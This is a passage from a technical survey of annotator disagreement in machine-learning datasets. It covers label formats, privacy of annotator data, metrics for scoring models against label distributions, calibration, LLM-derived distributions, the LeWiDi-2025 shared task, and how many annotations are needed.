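A third assumption is that demographic differences explain most disagreement. In earlier work on hate speech that Fleisig and colleagues cite, race, social media use and opinions about online toxicity helped to predict annotators' labels, but gender and education did not. Even with a personalised model for each user, someone must still decide when personalisation is appropriate. For example, a model that adapts to a user's beliefs might support misinformation that the user accepts.

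Quality control is difficult because the usual method, removing annotators who disagree with the rest, also removes minority views. Fleisig and colleagues suggest repeated questions, qualification tests, and control items with only one defensible answer. Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, then reject workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. The second condition protects a minority with several members, but not someone who is the only member of their community in the pool.

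Majority voting also requires choosing whose views count and which answers are acceptable, so these criticisms are a reason to state those choices rather than to merge labels. Most of the arguments for a single label are also compatible with weak perspectivism. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends publishing the raw annotations beside the final label, which preserves the information at little extra collection cost. Whether to train and test models on the disagreement depends on the task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* proposes checking whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth before choosing among merged labels, distributions and models of individual annotators.

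### What each format keeps and loses

| Format | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The most common answer | The size of the majority and all other answers |
| Mean score | The average position on a scale | Whether ratings cluster together or split |
| Label distribution | The share of people who gave each answer | Who gave each answer, and why |
| Annotator-level labels | Each person's answers across items | Reasons, confidence and background |
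| Group-level distributions | Differences between recorded groups | Differences within groups |
| Set of acceptable answers | Every answer that people find reasonable | Which of those answers they prefer |
| Labels with confidence or explanations | How sure people were, or why they chose a label | Little, but collection costs more and self-reports can be wrong |

A majority label can exclude whole items as well as individual votes. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) discusses a speech dataset in which three annotators judged each utterance and could choose several emotions, which they did in 1,272 evaluations. Researchers who use majority labels ignore the utterances without one.

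A mean score suits ratings that form a single cluster. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that averaging is inappropriate when ratings have several peaks. Ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a mean of 3, which none of the annotators chose and which is also the mean of four 3s.

A label distribution avoids this problem. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when uncertainty is genuine, the distribution is the correct target for a model, not an approximation of a hidden label. But the observed distribution is only an estimate, and a figure of 50% is much less reliable with two annotators than with two hundred. Datasets should therefore include the number of votes as well as the percentages.

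Group-level distributions show whether disagreement follows differences between social groups. Basile and colleagues describe a polarization index that compares agreement within groups with agreement between them and is high when each group agrees internally on a different label. Inferring an individual's view from a group average is an ecological fallacy, the error named in the title of *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), and *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns against treating a group as uniform. Many datasets also have too few annotators per item to compare groups on a single item, so the method in *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) attributes polarization to groups only across a whole dataset.

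Researchers collect sets of acceptable answers by asking annotators to choose every reasonable option instead of only one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot recover these sets from single choices, even when nobody makes a mistake, unless each possible set has its own option. If 60% of people answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, perhaps 60% accept only "yes", or perhaps everyone accepts both answers and 60% happened to pick "yes". Adding a "maybe" option for people who accept both solves this problem. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings without it.

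### Two even splits

Suppose ten people judge whether each of two images is harmful. The first is so dark that nobody can tell whether a person in it is holding a weapon or a toy, so everyone guesses. The second is a caricature of a religious figure. Five of the people belong to the religion and are certain that the caricature is harmful, while the other five are certain that it is not. Both images receive five votes each way, so they have the same label distribution, with an entropy of 1 bit and no majority label.

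| Data | Dark image | Caricature |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "harmful", overall | 50% | 50% |
| Share voting "harmful", by group | 60% and 40% | 100% and 0% |
| Agreement between pairs of people over many similar images | Every pair agrees about 44% of the time | 20 pairs always agree and 25 never do |
| Labels each person finds acceptable | Both | One |
| Confidence | Low | High |
| Explanations | The object is unclear | The caricature insults the religion, or it is legitimate satire |

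Anonymous annotator identifiers don't help distinguish the two kinds of image if the dataset has only one of each, because both show five votes against five. The two groups become visible only over many images. When guesses split five to five, each person agrees with four of the other nine, so any pair agrees about 44% of the time, whereas with the caricatures the same people always agree with one another. Recording group membership, confidence or explanations can reveal the difference from a single image.

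*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) offers a way to record confidence. Each annotation includes an uncertainty u between 0 and 1, and the remaining 1 − u is belief in the chosen label. When the method combines annotations, each one adds 2(1 − u)/u units of evidence for its label. If E is the total evidence, the combined uncertainty is 2/(2 + E).

Suppose both items get five votes each way, and u is 0.8 for everyone who judged the dark image and 0.1 for everyone who judged the caricature. Each vote on the dark image counts as 0.5 units, for a total of 5 and a combined uncertainty of 0.29. Each vote on the caricature counts as 18 units, for a total of 180 and a combined uncertainty of 0.01. The expected split is 50–50 for both, but it is much more certain for the caricature.

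The combined result can still mislead. If 360 equally unsure people split evenly over the dark image, they would also supply 180 units of evidence, and the two images would again look identical. Each person's confidence is therefore worth keeping as well as the total. Vasilakes and colleagues knew of no real dataset with all the kinds of uncertainty their method can represent, so they used artificial data to test how well it recovers true labels.

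A brighter copy might settle the disagreement over the first image. For the caricature, someone has to decide whose judgement to follow, and collecting more votes from the same two groups would not help.

### Documentation and privacy

Individual labels are hard to interpret without knowing how researchers collected them. Prabhakaran and colleagues ask developers to document how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned items to them. Fleisig and colleagues would add how many items each person labelled, which annotators or labels the researchers removed and why, and any limits on acceptable answers. The wording of the task can also affect the labels. In an experiment Fleisig and colleagues cite, people were less likely to say an outfit broke a dress code than to say it had the features the code prohibited. Collection dates are also useful, because views change over time.

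Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a 2024 survey which found that only a few datasets with individual labels included information about annotators' identity, though researchers have released more since. Privacy is one reason to be cautious about releasing such data. A record of someone's votes on hundreds of contested statements can reveal their politics or religion, and *When the Majority is Wrong* warns that detailed enough information may make annotators identifiable.

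Annotators with rare characteristics are especially easy to identify. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed had two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator. Someone who knew that a non-binary acquaintance had taken part could find all of that person's votes, even under a random identifier. Publishing only group-level distributions doesn't remove the risk, because the distribution for a group of one is that person's answer.

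Releasing individual labels is less risky for many datasets. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that it usually carries little risk for medical images, since the annotators are mostly professionals who have given informed consent. The paper recommends random identifiers, only loose links to institutions and times, a data-protection check, and an agreement that forbids misuse. These precautions conflict somewhat with Plank's advice to release as much metadata as possible, including how long each annotation took.

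*A View From Somewhere* (2023) presents a dataset of judgements about how similar faces look, along with each annotator's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity, published with their consent. The dataset uses random identifiers in place of the annotators' Amazon Mechanical Turk ones. This prevents anyone from looking up a worker's account directly, but an unusual combination of the four characteristics could still identify someone.

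Details about annotators are not always worth collecting. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* notes that they are sometimes irrelevant and that collecting them might violate annotators' privacy. Fleisig and colleagues add that repeatedly asking minority groups for their opinions can burden them without improving the service they receive. Researchers can limit the privacy risk by collecting only characteristics likely to affect the task, publishing broad categories such as age ranges, and sharing finer details only under a data-use agreement.

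## How is a model scored when people disagree on the answer?

A model can answer with a probability for each label. Its score then measures how far these probabilities are from the label distribution, which is the share of people who chose each label. For example, 60% of people call the split image harmful and 40% do not. Suppose model A gives "harmful" a probability of 100%, and model B gives it 55%.

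Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most probable label is the majority label. Both models give "harmful" the highest probability, so both are correct. Scoring them equally is reasonable if the model only has to make the majority's decision, since a filter built on either model would block the image. But accuracy doesn't show that A's prediction fails to reflect the 40% who disagree, while B's is close to the actual split.

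There are many alternatives to accuracy but no agreed standard. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) gives this as its reason for reporting five metrics.

### Distance between two distributions

In the formulas below, h is the share of people who chose a label, p is the model's probability for that label, and the sums run over the M labels. Each formula scores one item, and the score for a dataset is the average over its N items. Logarithms are to base 2.

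| Metric | Model A (100/0) | Model B (55/45) | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct | correct | Choosing the majority label |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.05 | Small differences in probability, all counted equally |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | 0.007 | Leaving some probability for every label that people chose |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.24 | 0.002 | Similar distributions, with a limit on the penalty |
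| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.005 | Avoiding large differences |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.40 | 0.05 | Being close on an ordered scale |

All of these except accuracy are 0 for a perfect match. They are calculated as if the human shares were exact, but shares based on a few annotations are rough estimates and can distort the scores.

Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move to another label for the two distributions to match:

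TV = ½ Σ |p − h|

For model A, TV is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.40. Some papers, including *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), leave out the ½ and call the result Manhattan distance, which would be 0.80 for A and 0.10 for B. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) turn TV into a score where higher is better, called soft accuracy. It is Σ min(p, h), which equals 1 − TV, so A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.95. Soft accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy when people are unanimous and the model is certain.

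Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that people often chose:

KL(h‖p) = Σ h log₂(h / p)

Model A gives no probability to a label that 40% of people chose, so the KL divergence formula divides 0.4 by 0 and the result is infinite. One such item makes the average for the whole dataset infinite. If A answered 99/1 instead, its divergence would be 1.7 bits, and at 99.9/0.1 it would be 3.0 bits, while total variation would only rise from 0.390 to 0.399. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and is only 0.74 bits from A's original answer to the human split. Cross-entropy, another common metric, is KL divergence plus the human entropy. It ranks models in the same order on the same items, but a model that matched the human split exactly would still score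 0.97 bits on the split image.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, m = (h + p) / 2:

JS = ½ KL(h‖m) + ½ KL(p‖m)

The midpoint for model A is 80/20, which gives both labels some probability. The result always lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same if the two distributions are swapped. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) takes the square root, which gives 0.49 for A and 0.04 for B. Papers use "JSD" for both the original value and its square root, so their figures are not always comparable.

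Subtracting the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 1 gives a score where higher is better, but it can make a model look better than it is. Model A would get 0.76. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy is never higher than this score. In their example, people split evenly between two answers and the model predicts a 20/80 split, which gives a soft accuracy of 0.7 but a Jensen–Shannon score above 0.9.

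The Brier score squares the differences:

Brier = Σ (p − h)²

The Brier score squares errors, so large ones count for more. Model A's error is 8 times model B's by total variation and 64 times by the Brier score. The Brier score is also strictly proper, so a model gets the best expected score only by predicting the true split, even when the score is calculated from a sample of votes.

None of these metrics takes account of the order of the labels. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, does. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. On a scale with evenly spaced points, the formula is

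EMD = Σ |P − H|

where P and H are the model's and the people's cumulative shares, meaning the share at or below each point. Suppose people rate the image on a five-point scale of harmfulness, 60% choose 4 and 40% choose 3, and the model puts all its probability on 4. It has to move 0.4 by one point, so the distance is 0.4. If the 40% had chosen 1 instead, it would have to move 0.4 by three points, and the distance would be 1.2. Total variation is 0.40 in both cases.

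### Finding the items that people dispute

A model's predictions can be close to the human label distributions on average without identifying which items people dispute. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, tested a model on textual entailment items from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 annotations per item. The model was overconfident, so they applied temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant and here made every prediction less extreme. On one part of the dataset, KL divergence from the human distributions fell from 0.548 to 0.281, while accuracy stayed at 71.0%. Smoothing the predictions until their average entropy exceeded that of the human labels reduced the divergence further. The smoothed model also gave more probability to combinations that people rarely choose, such as both "true" and "false" for the same item.

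Entropy correlation is a check on this. It measures how closely the entropy of the model's probabilities correlates with the entropy of the human labels across items. It is high when the model is least certain about the items people disagree on most. It needs many items because each item provides only one pair of entropies. On the split image, the human entropy is 0.97 bits, model A's is 0 and model B's is 0.99. If B answered 55/45 to every item, its entropy would be constant and the correlation would be undefined.

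Entropy correlation also doesn't measure which label the model favours. A model that answers 40/60 to the split image has the same entropy as the people, but it favours the label fewer people chose. The metric therefore needs to be used with a distance measure or accuracy.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of metric can differ. Kohli trained the same model on ChaosNLI with three kinds of target: the majority label, a smoothed majority label, and the distribution of all 100 annotations. Smoothing takes a fixed share of the probability, 30% in the version below, and spreads it evenly over the labels.

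| Training target | Accuracy | KL divergence | Brier score | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed majority label | 77.4% | 0.177 | 0.095 | 0.460 |
| Label distribution | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.643 |

Smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence and the Brier score without extra annotations, but it did not improve entropy correlation. The smoothed targets are equally uncertain for every item, so they don't indicate which items are ambiguous. The model trained on label distributions kept its advantage when Kohli built the targets from 80 annotators' labels and tested the model against the labels of the other 20.

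Accuracy-like scores can miss differences in how well models predict disagreement. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators judged whether tweets contained an argument with an unstated premise. One model was trained to predict the share of "yes" votes, and another to predict how the five votes would fall. Their F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were 0.671 and 0.675. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the entropy of the annotators' votes was 0.17 for the first and 0.28 for the second, so even the better model only weakly predicted which tweets people would dispute. The paper also warns that a prediction close to 50/50 gives a small distance from the annotators' votes on disputed items, even if the model has learned nothing about those items.

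### Calibration when people disagree

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into groups by the probability of the model's top label, then compare accuracy and average confidence in each group:

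ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here the sum runs over the groups and n is the number of items in a group.

When "correct" means matching the majority label, calibration error penalises a model that accurately reports the human split. Suppose people split 60/40 on each of 100 images, always with "harmful" in the majority. A model that reports 60/40 every time matches the majority label on all 100 images. Its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 60%, so its calibration error is 0.40. Model A, which gives "harmful" 100% every time, has an error of 0 and appears perfectly calibrated, while Model B's error is 0.45.

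Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in real data in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They compared a standard language model with an imaginary "oracle" that outputs the exact distribution of the 100 annotations for each ChaosNLI item. The oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the language model's 0.14. Similarly, Kohli's model trained on majority labels had a lower ordinary calibration error than the one trained on label distributions (0.036 against 0.098), even though its predictions were further from the shares of annotators who chose each label.

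A prediction of "60% harmful" can mean either a 60% chance that a randomly chosen person would call the image harmful, or a 60% chance that most people would. If 60% of people are known to call the image harmful, the first probability is 60% and the second is 100%. Ordinary calibration tests the second. It is still appropriate when a written policy determines one right label and the model's confidence is meant to be its chance of finding that label.

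An answer of 50/50 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model predicts an even split or that it cannot predict how people will split. The model of votes in the enthymeme study separates these cases by predicting a range of possible shares, which is narrow in the first case and wide in the second.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with the human distribution on each item instead. They use three measures: total variation, the difference between the model's entropy and the human entropy, and whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as people do. Temperature scaling cut the language model's ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but average total variation only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that were almost exactly right.

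To see what a good result looks like, the researchers drew 20 of the 100 annotations for each item and scored their distribution as if it were a model's prediction. Two such samples had almost the same pattern of errors, and both were far better than the language model. The comparison slightly favours the human samples, because their 20 annotations were among the 100 used to score them.

Another option is to keep the groups but replace accuracy with the average share of annotators who chose the label. If a model gives "harmful" a probability of about 60% for a group of items, about 60% of the votes on those items should be for "harmful". On this measure, Kohli's distribution-trained model had an error of 0.031, compared with 0.090 for the majority-trained one. But a model can score well on this measure without being able to tell items apart. If annotators all agree that half the images are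 harmful and the other half harmless, a model that answers 50/50 for every image has an error of 0.

The Brier score includes both qualities, and Kohli splits it into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error within groups, so lower is better. Resolution is how much the human shares differ between groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty is how much the human shares vary across the whole dataset, so it does not depend on the model. Smoothing the majority labels improved reliability from 0.033 to 0.012 but left resolution almost unchanged, at 0.161 against 0.160. Training on label distributions improved reliability to 0.005 and resolution to 0.171.

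### Getting a distribution from a language model

A classifier trained for a task outputs a probability for each label. With a general-purpose language model, the researcher has to choose how to obtain the probabilities, and the three main methods measure different things.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model is to write each answer next | Often much more concentrated than human opinion |
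| Repeated sampling | How often the model gives each answer over many separate runs | Sampling error |
| Asking for percentages | The model's stated estimate of how people would answer | May not match how the model itself answers |

If the model answers immediately, repeated sampling at the default temperature estimates the token probabilities. With 30 runs and a true probability of 60%, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the model reasons before answering, repeated sampling also includes the variation between lines of reasoning, which the token probabilities at the end of a single line do not.

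Neither method involves asking the model how people disagree. A model may estimate that 60% of people would call an image harmful and still answer "harmful" every time, because that is the most likely answer. It would look like model A if measured by its token probabilities, but could look like model B if measured by the percentages it states.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) measured this difference in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women answered survey questions, including how likely they were to read particular books. They asked for 30 answers in a single reply instead of separate runs, so the answers were not independent samples, because the model can take its earlier answers into account when it writes the next one. The table gives the average total variation from the real survey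 answers.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The token probabilities had a larger error than giving every answer the same probability, which would have scored 0.363. Part of the error in the middle column was unavoidable, since even 30 samples drawn directly from the human answers would have had an error of 0.115. Temperature scaling reduced the error of GPT-4's token probabilities to 0.273, which suggests that they contained useful information but were too extreme.

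In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues told the models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities did not match the probability they were given, but the sequences of flips they generated and the percentages they stated came much closer.

These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that changing the method moved GPT-4's score by more than the models differed under the same method. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) chose stated percentages because of this study. Stated percentages suit a model meant to predict how the public would divide. If the model will act as a judge and give one verdict per item, token probabilities or repeated sampling describe its behaviour better. Researchers can also combine repeated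 sampling with percentages by asking for them several times and averaging the replies.

### Which training methods and metrics work best

Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets, five public and one private. The datasets covered hate speech, offensiveness, misogyny in Arabic, textual entailment, moral sentiment and areas of law, and averaged between 3 and 100 annotations per item. For each dataset except the Arabic one, the researchers trained a small language model and a larger one with 8 billion parameters.

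Two of the simplest methods, repeated labelling and training on the label distribution, did best. Repeated labelling treats every annotation as a separate training example, so an item with five annotations appears five times. Each method beat training on the majority label in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Most of the exceptions involved accuracy or F1 measured against the majority label, where a model trained on that label has a natural advantage.

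Surprisingly, training a model directly on an evaluation metric rarely gave a better score on that metric. The two simple methods matched or beat this approach in 23 of 26 comparisons. Repeated labelling did better than label distributions with the larger model on some datasets, but it makes training slower, since 100 annotations per item make the training data 100 times larger.

To test the metrics, Kurniawan and colleagues asked 18 practising lawyers to read descriptions of legal problems and choose which of two methods had identified the relevant areas of law more accurately. The researchers turned about 1,200 of these judgements into a score for each method and calculated how well each metric's results correlated with those scores.

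| Metric | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against the majority label | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Soft F1 extends soft accuracy to items that can have several labels at once. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting it with the Jensen–Shannon score, and focusing on soft F1 when readers need a figure they can interpret. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one dataset, none of the larger model's correlations was statistically significant, and ordinary F1 did almost as well as soft F1 for the small model.

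They also conclude that entropy correlation is a poor metric, whereas Kohli considers it the clearest sign that a model has learned which items are ambiguous. The two findings are compatible because the lawyers judged which output was more accurate for a single problem. That comparison cannot show whether, across a dataset, a model is more uncertain about the items people disagree on more. Someone who wants to send disputed items to human reviewers needs to know this.

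### The 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same data and the organisers score their predictions. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The task used four datasets, including the first-round labels from VariErr NLI.

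| Dataset | Judgement | Items (N) | Annotations per item (K) | Annotators (R) | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic is the reply? | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | 872 | 1 to 6 |
| MultiPICo | Is the reply ironic? (nine languages) | 18,778 | 2 to 21 | 506 | Yes or no |
| Paraphrase | Do the questions mean the same? | 500 | 4 | 4 | −5 to 5 |
| VariErr NLI | Is the hypothesis true, false or neither? | 500 | 1 to 6 | 4 | Three, with several allowed |

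Teams could predict the label distribution for each item, each annotator's label, or both. The organisers dropped cross-entropy, which earlier editions had used, because several of them had previously found that it behaved counterintuitively. They scored distributions by Manhattan distance for irony and VariErr NLI, and by earth mover's distance for the two rating scales. They scored predictions of individual labels by the share that were wrong for irony and VariErr NLI, and by the average error divided by the length of the scale for the rating scales.

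Scoring the predicted distribution of labels can favour a different model than scoring the predicted label for each annotator. Suppose three of five annotators call an image harmful. A model that predicts the 3–2 split correctly but gets both dissenters wrong has four of the five individual labels wrong: those of the two people it predicted would dissent and the two who did. A model that predicts "harmful" for everyone gets the distribution wrong but only two individual labels wrong.

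The next table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer from the training data. Manhattan distances are halved to give total variation, and lower is better throughout.

| Dataset | Distribution: best | Distribution: baseline | Individuals: best | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.75 points | 1.17 points | 0.156 | 0.239 |
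| Irony | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 0.98 points | 3.23 points | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VariErr NLI | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The distances in points are not comparable between the two scales, because the largest possible error is 5 points for sarcasm and 10 for paraphrase.

Predicting individual annotators' labels was hardest for irony. The best system got 28.9% of labels wrong, only slightly better than the baseline's 31.6%, and no other team beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators may be the reason. The paraphrase and VariErr NLI datasets had only four annotators each, who also explained their answers. The three best systems at predicting individual labels on those datasets used these explanations, so their results may not apply to ordinary datasets, which rarely include explanations.

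The Opt-ICL system came first overall in both kinds of scoring. It gave a language model examples of each annotator's previous labels and prompted the model to predict that person's next one. The top three systems all predicted individual labels first and then combined them into a distribution. Information about annotators' past behaviour helped several teams. Demographic information made almost no difference to Opt-ICL, but another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions.

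Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system can predict the judgements of people it has no examples from. The datasets contained only text, and Leonardelli and colleagues leave open whether the same methods would work for images or speech.

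## How many annotations does it take to know how people judge one item?

The number depends on what a researcher wants to know about the item. The table gives an example for each of four goals.

| Goal | Example | Annotations needed (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the majority label | People split 60/40, and the vote should pick the right side 95% of the time | About 65 |
| Estimate the share of people who choose a label | The estimate should be within 10 percentage points when people split about evenly | 96 |
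| Notice a minority view | One person in ten holds the view, and it should appear at least once with 95% probability | 29 |
| Get an average rating that separates items reliably | A single rating has a reliability of 0.24, and the average should reach 0.8 | 13 |

All four calculations assume that annotators are drawn independently and at random from the population whose judgement matters. In this section, p is the true share of that population that would choose a given label, h is the share of the item's K annotators who chose it, and q is the probability a model assigns to it.

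### The majority label

Suppose 60% of people would call an image harmful. Three annotators give the right majority label if at least two of them say "harmful", which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 65%. That is only slightly better than the 60% chance with one annotator. With five annotators, the chance rises to 68%.

| True split | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 11 | K = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
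| 60/40 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 83% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |

The usual three to five annotations are enough for items that most people agree on, but not for close ones. If people split 60/40 on an item, it takes about 41 annotations for the majority label to match the majority view in the population 90% of the time. If they split 51/49, no realistic number is enough, although the majority label is then a poor summary of what people think.

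ChaosNLI shows how often a majority vote among a few annotators is wrong in practice. It contains 100 new annotations for each of 4,645 items from three older English datasets. Later studies mostly use the two parts on textual entailment, which have 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. Those items already had five labels each, and the researchers deliberately chose ones where only three of the five agreed. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* introduced the dataset and reported that the majority among the 100 annotators differed from the original majority on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

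In one of these items, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators decide whether it follows that she is listening to music. According to three of the original five labels, it does, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that she may or may not be listening to music.

These rates would be much lower for ordinary items. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets the researchers chose from, though more labels might have changed if they had collected new annotations for the remaining items. The two votes also aren't quite comparable, because one of the five SNLI labels came from the person who wrote the statement to fit that label (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024, *More Labels or Cases?*).

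Even 100 annotations per item don't always settle the majority label. In ChaosNLI, 100 people labeled each item, and another 100 then labeled 200 items from the SNLI part and 200 from the MNLI part. The two groups' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items.

### The share of people who choose a label

Estimating a share is like running an opinion poll on a single item. The standard error of the observed share is

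SE = √(p(1 − p) / K)

and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. Solving for K gives the number of annotations needed for a margin of e:

K = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The margin of error is widest when people split evenly (p = 0.5). In that case, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 annotations.

| Annotations (K) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 96 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
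| Margin of error at p = 0.5, in points | ±44 | ±31 | ±22 | ±14 | ±10 | ±5 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many annotations. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formulas to set the number of answers sampled from a language model for each question at 100.

That paper also warns that the simple margin is unreliable when K is small or p is close to 0 or 1. The split image from the first section, which three of five people called harmful, shows why. The simple formula, with h in place of p, gives a range from 17% to 103%, which is impossible. If all five people had agreed, it would give a margin of zero. The paper suggests the Wilson interval as an alternative:

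(h + z²/2K ± z√(h(1 − h)/K + z²/4K²)) / (1 + z²/K), with z = 1.96

For the 3–2 vote, this gives a range from 23% to 88%, so the five votes hardly show whether most people find the image harmful. For a 5–0 vote, the range is 57% to 100%.

Unanimity among five people is therefore weak evidence of unanimity in the population. If one person in ten would dissent, five annotators will still all agree 59% of the time. A pilot for ChaosNLI collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original labels had agreed. The new labels showed some disagreement, with an average entropy of 0.31 bits, but much less than the 0.80 bits for the SNLI items chosen for disagreement.

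A researcher may also want to know whether ratings on a scale form two peaks, which suggests that people are polarized. *Are we chasing ghosts?* repeatedly drew random sets of annotators and checked how much a measure of polarization varied between sets. The estimates became more stable as the sets grew, but improved little beyond about 20 annotators per item. Almost all the evidence for larger numbers of annotators comes from DICES, a pair of datasets in which people rated the safety of conversations with chatbots. The measure was an average over many conversations, so judging whether a single conversation is polarizing probably takes more than 20 annotators.

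### Views held by a minority

Sometimes the exact share matters less than whether anyone objects at all. For example, a developer might want to know whether some people see an insult in an image that most people find harmless. The probability that at least one of K annotators holds a view with share p is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With five annotators, a view that 10% of people hold has only a 41% chance of appearing at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 annotators, the smallest number K for which 0.9^K is below 0.05. For a view held by a fraction p of people, the number needed is roughly 3/p, which gives 30 here.

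| Share of people who hold the view | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators needed to see it once | 14 | 29 | 59 | 299 |

A single dissenting vote could also be a mistake. If each annotator had a 5% chance of choosing "harmful" by mistake, 29 annotators would produce at least one false objection 77% of the time, even if nobody objected. Requiring at least two dissenting votes gives some protection, but it raises the number of annotators needed to detect a view held by 10% of people from 29 to 46. Asking the dissenter for a reason may be cheaper than paying for the extra annotations.

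### A reliable average rating

For ratings on a scale, the goal is often an average that shows which items people rate higher than others. How hard this is depends on the within-item variance, V_w, which measures how much ratings of the same item differ, and the between-item variance, V_b, which measures how much the items' true averages differ. The reliability of a single rating is the between-item share of the total:

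r = V_b / (V_b + V_w)

Averaging K ratings divides the within-item variance by K and leaves the between-item variance unchanged. The reliability of the average is therefore V_b / (V_b + V_w/K), which can be rewritten as the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

R is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of K annotators. To find the number of ratings for a target reliability, the formula becomes

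K = R/(1 − R) × (1 − r)/r

In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 people to rate how strongly a property applies to a word, such as how unpleasant a knife is. Some people saw the word alone, and others saw it in a sentence written to strengthen or weaken the association. The reliability of a single rating was low, at 0.40 for words alone, 0.27 in the weakening sentences and 0.24 in the strengthening ones. With r = 0.24, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 4 × 0.76 / 0.24 = 12.7 ratings, rounded up to 13, and reaching 0.9 takes 29.

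| Reliability of one rating | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Needed for 0.8 | Needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 13 | 29 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 3 | 7 |

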